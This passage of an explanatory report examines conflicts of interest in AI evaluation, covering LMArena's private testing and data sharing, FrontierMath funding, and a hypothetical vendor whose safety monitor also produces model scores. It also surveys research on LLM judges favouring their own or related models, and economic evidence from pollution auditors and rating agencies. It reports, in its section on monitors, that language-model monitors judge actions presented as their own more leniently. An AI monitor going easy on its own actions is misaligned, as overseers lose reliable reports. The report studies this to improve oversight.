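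Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked. It also accepted a further commission from OpenAI for harder problems. It defends the original deal by saying that a test of this quality is expensive and that it had approached several other funders first. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. But when Epoch announced the partnership in December, it did not say who owned the problems or who could read them, and those facts matter more than the funder's name for interpreting the score.

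### Arena's data and the developers who receive it

A developer that has seen many of Arena's past prompts can prepare for future ones, even though visitors write new prompts every day and nobody can leak them in advance. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

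Some developers receive far more Arena data than others. By the study's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to the model. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving them. Arena also showed some models more often. One Google model appeared in 34% of battles (comparisons between two models) on its highest day in the sample, while the highest share for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual gap, because each is the highest value from several days of roughly 100 to 200 observed battles, and developers with more models had more chances of a high value.

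To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each copy with a Llama model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The study's abstract reports the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. The improvement didn't carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

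*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (the company's name at the time), objects that ArenaHard is not Arena. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as the judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had already noted that its results correlate 98.6% with Arena's rankings. However, that correlation describes models in general and may be weaker for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment makes it likely that the data helps, but 112% is not an estimate of how much anyone gained on the live leaderboard.

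LMArena also disputes the claim that it neglects open models, and says they account for 40.9% of the total. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the study's low figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama, raises the study's figure to 38.6%.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That is also a commercial motive, even if it isn't about favouring a particular customer, because the site depends on volunteers to vote and has to keep them interested.

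### How many versions may a developer try?

The study is best known for its findings on private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names and see the results before deciding what to release. Its public data left out these tests, so Singh and colleagues wrote a program that visited the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They used the 5,864 battles it collected alongside about two million existing battle records and leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers.

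"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. No academic laboratory had any. The counts are approximate because they relied on the models' own statements about who made them, which can be wrong, and 14 models never named a maker. Meta was also preparing for a major launch during this period, so its lead over other developers may have been unusual.

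Suppose Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, with a true score of 1,300. Their measured scores would still differ slightly, because different visitors would judge them on different questions. If that noise is normally distributed, the best of 27 scores averages about two standard deviations above the true value. By the study's formula, one standard deviation is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. A developer that published only its best result would therefore report about 1,313 on average. The votes behind that score would be genuine, but readers would not see the other 26 results.

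| Equally good versions tried | Average lift of the best score, in standard deviations | Points, after 3,000 votes each | Points, after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 24.7 |

These are small amounts. On Arena's scale, a model 13 points ahead of another should win about 52% of the votes between them, and one 100 points ahead about 64%. But when the leading models are close, a few points can decide which model ranks first.

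LMArena estimates the effect of luck alone at around 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The study's appendix gives 17.7 for the same case, using a shortcut formula that somewhat overstates the average. The two sides disagree much more about variants that differ in quality. In the study's main simulation, testing 20 such variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for ten. LMArena correctly objects that these results depend on how much variation the researchers assumed.

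Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is 6.3 points, as before. The best result will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. Roughly 38 of those points reflect a better model, and about four are luck. This supports LMArena's argument that any large boost has to come from a better model, and that the purpose of a good test is to find the best one.

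The selection can still be unfair to competitors, because a developer with one entry has no variants to choose from. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that this kind of selection can let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one. The 38 points also mean only that the chosen variant wins more votes on Arena, and it may be no better at anything else.

The researchers tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena responds that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but Cohere could still have published the higher score and gained four places without improving the model. This was only one pair of copies, with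 margins of about 20 points, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain.

LMArena denies giving anyone special treatment. It says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could submit several variants. Even if everyone had known, a rule without a limit would mostly help companies that can afford to train dozens of versions.

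### When the published score belongs to another version

The ranking is also misleading if customers get a different model from the one that won the votes. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on Arena, and users then found that the version they could download seemed weaker. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena explained that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection. As with private testing, every vote was genuine, but the votes were for a different model from the one users could download.

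### Weights and definitions

Different weights gave Ostrey's model a different grade, and they can also change which model comes first. Suppose two models take three tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 72 | 75.7 | 74.25 |

Model B leads under equal weights, and model A leads when the first test counts for half. If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when the first test's weight passes about 40%. A platform could easily defend a weight of 35% or 45%, for example by arguing that the first test covers the most dangerous behaviour. If it knew the scores before it set the weights, it knew which model each choice would rank first. Publishing the separate test scores lets readers try other weights, and fixing the weights before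 testing prevents the platform from choosing them to suit the results.

Changing what a score measures can also change a ranking. On 30 September 2026, Arena redefined its "steerability" score for AI agents, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The old score measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. In a simplified example, one agent makes two mistakes in 100 turns and fixes one, while another makes 20 and fixes 16. The second agent would have led by 80% to 50% under the old score, even though it left four mistakes unfixed and the first left one. The new method counts every turn that Arena can judge, so it also rewards a model for getting things right the first time.

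That is a sensible correction. Arena says the newest frontier models need correcting less often, so the change also favours recent models from large developers, some of which are Arena's customers. Because the change has merit and also suits Arena commercially, an outsider can't tell how much each reason counted. Arena published its reasons and promised to release recalculated scores. It did the same two weeks later, when it redefined how it scores agents' use of the command line and many models changed position.

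### When to retest and when to stop

A ranking also depends on which models continue to be compared. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The researchers emphasise that this affected open models more, but the difference was modest. It affected about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

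Removing a model can also change the ranks of the remaining models. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. The researchers simulated four models over 2,000 battles in which visitors' questions gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Model D lost to B nine times out of ten on the first task but beat it eight times out of ten on the second. When they withdrew D halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses. The final order of the four models changed, although every battle was recorded correctly.

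Choosing which votes to count can also change a ranking. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined most of those leaderboards in June. The log doesn't include a reason, so readers can't judge whether the recalculation was justified. There may be a good reason, such as a change to the model itself.

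### What Arena has changed since the study

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The next table compares them with the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every result permanently, including private ones | Developers receive private results, and Arena removes the model afterwards |
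| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota, but examples of reasons for removal |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | A public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has accepted the last recommendation, rejected the first two, and made other changes that the researchers didn't ask for. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes the score down until it can test again. This directly addresses the Maverick problem. Arena also now keeps a public log of changes to its methods, and in May 2026 it reported and corrected two biases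 in a new source of votes, one of which favoured whichever answer appeared on the left.

The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for public models under test, and mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The later version omits both statements, though Arena may still follow both practices. Arena says it reweights votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores. But reweighting doesn't correct unequal access to data, and Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

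Arena's main protection against lucky scores is to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes" after release. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised 2,000 fresh votes, but only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but sets no number. Fresh votes remove the luck if Arena counts only those. If it combines them with the old votes, adding 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would cut a 12.7-point lift to about 6.3 points. The policy doesn't specify which votes count, and it doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried, so readers can't correct the scores themselves.

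## What goes wrong when the tool that monitors a model also produces its score?

Tarnbrook bases its public ranking on tests, but for clients such as Ostrey it also holds records of real use. A score based on those records would depend on both Ostrey's model and the quality of Tarnbrook's monitor, because a monitor counts only the incidents it detects.

### What the dashboard counts

Suppose Ostrey's agents complete a million runs in a month, and in 2,000 of them the agent does something harmful or unauthorised. Nobody knows that number. The share of runs that the monitor flags depends on three things: the true incident rate p, the monitor's recall r (the share of true incidents it flags) and its false positive rate f (the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags). The flagged rate q is

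q = r p + f (1 − p)

Here p is 0.2%. If recall is 50% and the false positive rate is 0.01%, the monitor flags 1,000 of the 2,000 incidents and about 100 of the 998,000 harmless runs, so the dashboard shows about 1,100 flags. Tarnbrook then releases an upgrade that raises recall to 80%. The next month Ostrey's agents behave as before, but the monitor flags 1,600 incidents and the same 100 harmless runs, so the dashboard shows about 1,700 flags, about 55% more.

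Anyone who knows r and f can work back to the true rate by solving the equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Both months then give 0.2%, or 2,000 incidents. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction is accurate only if the values of r and f are. If Tarnbrook claims 80% recall when the real figure is 50%, a reader will estimate 1,250 incidents from 1,100 flags and miss the other 750. The false positive rate needs even more care, because harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones. Apollo's published figures for Watcher are 93% recall on the most serious failures and a false positive rate "below 1%". Suppose a monitor with those figures flagged 5,000 of a million actions. That would imply about 5,400 serious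 failures if the false positive rate were zero, but none if it were 0.5%. "Below 1%" may be precise enough for a customer deciding whether the alerts will be a nuisance, but it is far too imprecise for estimating how often a model misbehaves.

### Why a vendor may prefer not to look harder

By improving its product, Tarnbrook worsened its client's record. If the monthly count is public, Ostrey has to explain a 55% rise to customers and journalists, and it may blame the monitor. Tarnbrook can avoid this by leaving recall at 50%.

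Reducing false alarms has no such drawback. If Tarnbrook halves them, the dashboard shows 50 fewer flags, and everyone is pleased. Both projects are honest engineering, but if Tarnbrook has the staff for only one, a published score gives it a reason to choose reducing false alarms, even if nobody decides to hide anything.

Other pressures favor the upgrade. Companies buy monitors to catch incidents, so recall is a selling point, and Ostrey's security staff would probably welcome the upgrade if the dashboard were private. Tarnbrook also sells filters to Ostrey's customers, and a higher count might help those sales. Tarnbrook could remove much of the problem by running the old and new monitors on the same month's traffic and publishing both counts. Readers would see 1,100 and 1,700 flags for the same runs and know that the difference came from the monitor.

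They would still need someone other than Tarnbrook to measure r and f. Recall is hard to measure because nobody sees the misses. At 50% recall, 1,000 missed incidents are spread among nearly 999,000 unflagged runs, so a reviewer reading those runs at random will find about one per thousand. Planting known incidents and counting how many the monitor catches takes much less work. If an outsider plants 100 and the monitor catches 80, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 71% to 87%. The dashboard's 1,700 flags would then correspond to about 1,850 to 2,250 true incidents.

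Planted incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as monitors judge actions presented as their own more leniently. They warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it is in use.

### Alert thresholds

A monitor typically gives each run a suspicion score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Customers often want to set that threshold themselves, which is reasonable because it determines how many alerts they have to review. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, 1,700 alerts a month take more than 280 hours, and Ostrey may decide to spend only half that time.

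Suppose Ostrey raises the threshold until recall falls from 80% to 40% and the false positive rate falls to 0.002%. The dashboard now shows about 820 flags. If Tarnbrook's published score uses those flags, Ostrey has halved its published incident rate by changing a setting. A more careful client, with more reviewers and a lower threshold, would look twice as bad. Tarnbrook could fix this by keeping the suspicion scores of all runs and calculating every client's published figure at one common threshold, whatever threshold each client uses for its alerts.

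### Tests made from the vendor's own catches

A vendor has to find test cases as well as choose which behaviours to test. Requests that its own filter has blocked are a tempting source, since they come from real users and take no extra work to collect.

Suppose real users try 1,000 different attacks and Tarnbrook's filter blocks 700 of them. If Tarnbrook builds a test from those 700, its filter scores 100%. An equally good competitor's filter that also blocks 700 of the 1,000, but a different mix, would block about 490 of the attacks in the test and score 70%. The test also favours any model sold with Tarnbrook's filter switched on, and weakness against the other 300 attacks doesn't lower a model's score, because the test leaves them out. Tarnbrook could avoid these problems by taking cases from traffic before the filter has sorted it, or by hiring outside testers to write them.

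### Clients with different traffic

Two companies with equally safe models can have very different incident rates, because one uses its model to answer questions about opening hours and the other lets agents edit its production software. In the next example, model X is twice as safe as model Y on each kind of task.

| | Routine tasks | Risky tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100 incidents in 100,000 runs (0.1%) | 2,700 in 900,000 (0.3%) | 2,800 in 1,000,000 (0.28%) |
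| Model Y | 1,800 incidents in 900,000 runs (0.2%) | 600 in 100,000 (0.6%) | 2,400 in 1,000,000 (0.24%) |

Model X still has the worse overall rate, because customers trust it with more of the risky work. A vendor can correct for this by comparing the models at the same share of risky tasks. If half of each model's tasks were risky, X's rate would be 0.2% and Y's 0.4%.

The monitor's error rates may also change with the traffic. A monitor that Tarnbrook tuned on coding agents could have 80% recall there and 50% in a hospital's chat service, so a single published value of r would be wrong for at least one of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, assumed that a model's error rates would carry over from one set of data to another. It used a language model to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and measured that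 model's error rates on a small set of labelled pairs. It then applied a correction based on those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, though the labelled set had none of those. The study calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

### What only the vendor sees

Vendors' records are still useful, and for rare failures they may be the best evidence available. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it. In a million real runs it happens about ten times, and a monitor with 80% recall flags about eight of them. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the monitor also raises about 100 false alarms, and one person can sort through all the flagged runs in a few days.

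Vendors also see what people do with a model. Test writers have to guess, and they seldom have a company's real files or a task that runs for several days. Clients are unlikely to give strangers records of this work. If Tarnbrook may not use its records for scoring, often the only other party that could is Ostrey, whose conflict of interest is worse.

This is a strong argument for using vendors' monitoring data, but a weaker one for letting vendors alone score the models, since an outsider can measure r and f without reading every customer's conversations. Tarnbrook's records also cover only its clients, so they can reveal a new kind of failure in Ostrey's model but can't show whether a rival's model has it too.

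### Do LLM judges favour their own answers?

Tarnbrook uses an LLM judge to label answers in its tests, and its monitor may well contain one. An LLM judge has a recall and a false positive rate, like any other detector. Its errors may also depend on which model wrote the answer, which would matter a great deal if Tarnbrook's judge were Ostrey's model.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. They asked every question twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, because order alone changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. All three models favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could also pick out its own writing with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers trained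 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models favoured it more as they got better at recognising it.

A judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and concluded that much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate, but that some harmful self-preference remained when the judge itself had got the task wrong.

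In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt most of that remainder too. A judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing when it grades answers to it. So they took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its competitor's, replaced it with an equally bad answer from a third model, and checked whether the judge was less generous. The judge was less generous by a statistically significant margin in about half of the experiments, but the margin was smaller than the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of that self-preference remained. The effect reversed on the news summaries from the 2024 study, where GPT-4 was harsher on its own bad summaries than on other models'. In some cases, self-preference persisted. On a general knowledge test, for example, Llama 3.3 was still about 23 percentage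 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

Most of the judges in that study were small or old, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges that included GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. Each judge had to say whether an answer met a specific requirement, and for two of the three sets of tasks a computer program could check the verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The ratio makes the problem sound worse than it is, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code and seldom passed code it should have failed. Comparing cases of similar difficulty reduced the ratio, but it stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups.

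On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 overscored itself by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to a vote of five models. Llama 4 Maverick scored itself less leniently than it scored others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear bias. Because the comparison was with a vote of models, the 4 points estimate how GPT-5 differs from other judges, not from doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Roytburg and colleagues show that the usual way of measuring self-preference exaggerates it. Pombal and colleagues use a looser version of Roytburg's control, comparing each judge's mistakes about its own answers with its mistakes about other models' answers, and still find a bias in some strong judges. A platform therefore has to check each judge on each task rather than assume that the judge is or isn't biased.

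### Judges related to the models they grade

The problem remains when the judge is a different model from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from four older families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), which made 9,312 comparisons of answers by other members of those families. It measured whether each judge gave its own family's answers more support than the other three judges did. Without that comparison between judges, Qwen appears to be the most biased, mostly because its answers were the best. Under this measure, every family favoured its own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and adding human labels as a control for quality didn't reduce the effect.

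The connection between a judge and the model it scores can be harder to see than a shared brand name. Developers often train models on answers written by other developers' models, and a judge may favour models that learned from its answers. Bansal and Maini showed this with simulated data curators, using GPT-4o and Claude. Li, Sun and colleagues studied it more fully in *Preference Leakage* (2025). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies.

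The study's leakage score measures by what percentage a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. For example, the score would be 23.6% if each judge gave its own student 61.8% of the wins and the other judge gave the same student 38.2%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with a small Mistral model as the student, the score fell as the relationship grew more distant.

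| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer, same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect was close to zero for both students. Where it did occur, the judges seemed to respond to style. They could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a simple classifier could tell the students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style also roughly halved the bias in one pair.

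A judge from a company with no connection to Ostrey could still favour Ostrey's model if Ostrey had trained the model on that judge's answers. Few developers publish where their training data came from, so Tarnbrook might not know that this had happened.

### Mixed panels

A common remedy is to let several judges vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families and found that it did better than one large judge, with less bias towards any one family and at less than a seventh of the cost. Pombal and colleagues also found that a panel of models from five families reduced self-preference, though some remained.

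Panels add much less independent evidence than the number of judges suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The number of effective votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) c)

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. At that correlation, no panel of any size could exceed about 2.6 votes. When all nine judges agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about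 two effective votes from 32 judges on similar questions.

Those results concern accuracy, but a platform with a conflict of interest also wants a panel to stop one developer's model from deciding its own grade. Two effective votes may be enough for that. But someone has to choose the panel, and Awuni and colleagues found that changing its make-up altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A vendor that picks the judges after seeing the results therefore has another way to influence which model wins.

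A panel also cannot remove a bias that all its members share, because they would agree on the same wrong answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first had almost disappeared in the latest judges, but all five still had a bias related to answer length.

### Human spot checks

People can catch shared errors if they label a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's error rates, then corrects the scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula. In its example, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a raw score of 66, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84, so the 30-point gap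 shrinks to 18 before the correction restores it. With a judge like that, about 200 labelled answers can be enough to bring the margin of error within roughly five points either way.

The sample has to include each model separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, and self-preference violates that assumption. Suppose Ostrey's model and a rival's both give acceptable answers 80% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of acceptable answers from either model, but it also accepts 30% of Ostrey's unacceptable answers and only 10% of the rival's. The raw scores are 82 for Ostrey and 78 for the rival. If Tarnbrook pools the labels and corrects both scores with the average rate of 20%, they become 82.7 and 77.3, and the false gap grows from 4 points to more than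 5. If it uses each model's own rate, both corrected scores are 80.

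## What happened in other industries when graders sold services to those they graded?

Tarnbrook's incentives are hypothetical, but auditors and rating agencies have faced similar incentives for decades, and economists have measured how some of them behaved. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as a developer does in a developer-pays arrangement. Under the rules, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000, so auditors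 were probably skipping many of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
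- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also remeasured pollution at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors beforehand that they might.

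Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

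Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

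The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded the limit tenfold.

The experiment shows that the whole package produced these results, but it can't isolate the effect of any one part. Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began together. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests the bonus helped, but the experiment had no comparison group of plants with the other three changes and no bonus that year.

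Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes also depend on one another. If a central pool pays but plants still choose, they can choose a lenient auditor. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can pocket the extra money. Pooled or government funding of AI evaluators, which Anthropic says it prefers in the long term, would copy only one of the four changes.

Two years may also be too short to show how people would adapt. For example, the staff who do the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors. The regulator was also unusually willing. It approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

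### Indian rating agencies that sold consulting

The Gujarat experiment tested the effects of payment for the grade itself, but Tarnbrook's conflict comes from the other things it sells. The closest parallel is a credit rating agency that grades how likely a company is to repay its debts and also sells that company advice.

In 2010 India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to disclose how much of their income from each company came from services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018) used these disclosures in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, with 26,760 observations that each cover one company, one agency and one year. Only 473 of the companies ever bought other services, such as risk management advice.

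Companies that bought consulting from a credit rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than other companies, after adjusting for industry. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+. Most of that gap probably arose because the clients tended to be larger, more profitable and less indebted. So Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company consulting rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't.

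The original gap shrank by nine-tenths in the fairer comparison. Attributing the whole difference between Tarnbrook's clients and other developers to bias could be an equally large mistake.

Many Indian investment rules depend on whether a rating reaches AA− or BBB−. Among companies that had a rating just below one of these thresholds and whose agencies disagreed, the consulting agency's rating was about one notch higher, which is more than the average difference. Baghai and Becker urge caution about this result because they used the ratings themselves to pick these companies. Companies that paid more for consulting also tended to get better ratings, though the median client paid only about 520,000 rupees a year, or less than $8,000.

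Consulting clients defaulted about one percentage point more often over the following year than other companies with the same rating, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. If a consulting agency had given higher ratings because it had learned something good about its clients, they should have defaulted no more often than the other companies. Among companies with low ratings, the estimated difference in default rates was 12 points, but that estimate is based on fewer than 50 observations of consulting clients.

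This makes an innocent explanation unlikely, but it doesn't prove that agencies sold good ratings. Clients may have learned through the consulting work how to score well on the agency's models. Similarly, if Ostrey uses Tarnbrook's monitor every day, it learns what the monitor flags and may do better on Tarnbrook's tests without any favouritism.

The agencies sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, with firewalls between the two businesses. A 2018 column in Business Standard reported that all the agencies said the conflict didn't apply to them because of these firewalls. Baghai and Becker found bias despite the firewalls, although it might have been larger without them. Apollo's separate product team for Watcher is a similar safeguard, so it deserves only partial trust.

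The main comparison relies on companies rated by more than one agency, which make up 19% of the observations and may care more about their ratings than most. The evidence from elsewhere isn't unanimous. Baghai and Becker cite a small study of US bonds by Butler and Cornaggia that found no significant link between the fees a company paid and its rating, though they add that the sample may have been too small to detect one.

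### Sustainability ratings after Moody's and S&P bought the raters

In 2019 the credit rating agency Moody's announced that it was buying a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and its rival S&P bought the ratings business of RobecoSAM. Both acquired businesses graded companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but companies pay Moody's and S&P for their credit ratings, so after the purchases each ESG rater was grading its new owner's clients.

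*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) examined more than 25,000 ratings from before and after the purchases. It compared companies that were already credit rating clients with companies that weren't, and used three other ESG raters as a benchmark. If a client had really become greener, the other raters should have raised its rating too.

Clients' ESG ratings rose by about 17% of a standard deviation, enough to move a company from the middle of a normal curve to about the 57th percentile. The Business Times' *Credit ratings clients of Moody’s, S&P had better ESG scores* reported increases of 1.3 points for Moody's clients and 2.0 points for S&P's, based on an earlier version of the study. The effect was larger for companies that did more credit rating business with the new owner. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG record, possibly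 because outsiders could more easily catch an inflated rating.

No event like a default shows whether a sustainability rating was right, so the researchers checked the ratings against later ESG news about the same companies. After the purchases, the ratings predicted that news less well. This counts against the idea that Moody's and S&P improved the ratings by sharing what they knew about their clients. News is a weaker check than default because it depends on what journalists choose to cover. Li and colleagues also don't know how the bias arose. Analysts may have scored clients generously where they had discretion, or the raters may have changed their methods.

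The ESG raters were tied to these clients through their new owners' business. The same thing can happen when a large company buys an AI testing firm, as Cisco did with Galileo. The firm may keep the same staff and tests, but its results could now upset its new owner's customers.

Shared ownership may have a similar effect. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2022) found that companies received higher ESG ratings when they shared major shareholders with the rater, especially if those shareholders owned a large part of the rater. Andreessen Horowitz is in a similar position, having invested in scoring platforms and in the developers they grade. The evidence is still thin. According to a summary from HKU Business School, the study covered a short period early in the market's history. The results fit owners' influence better than other explanations, but the researchers didn't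 claim to have settled the question.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the limits that followed

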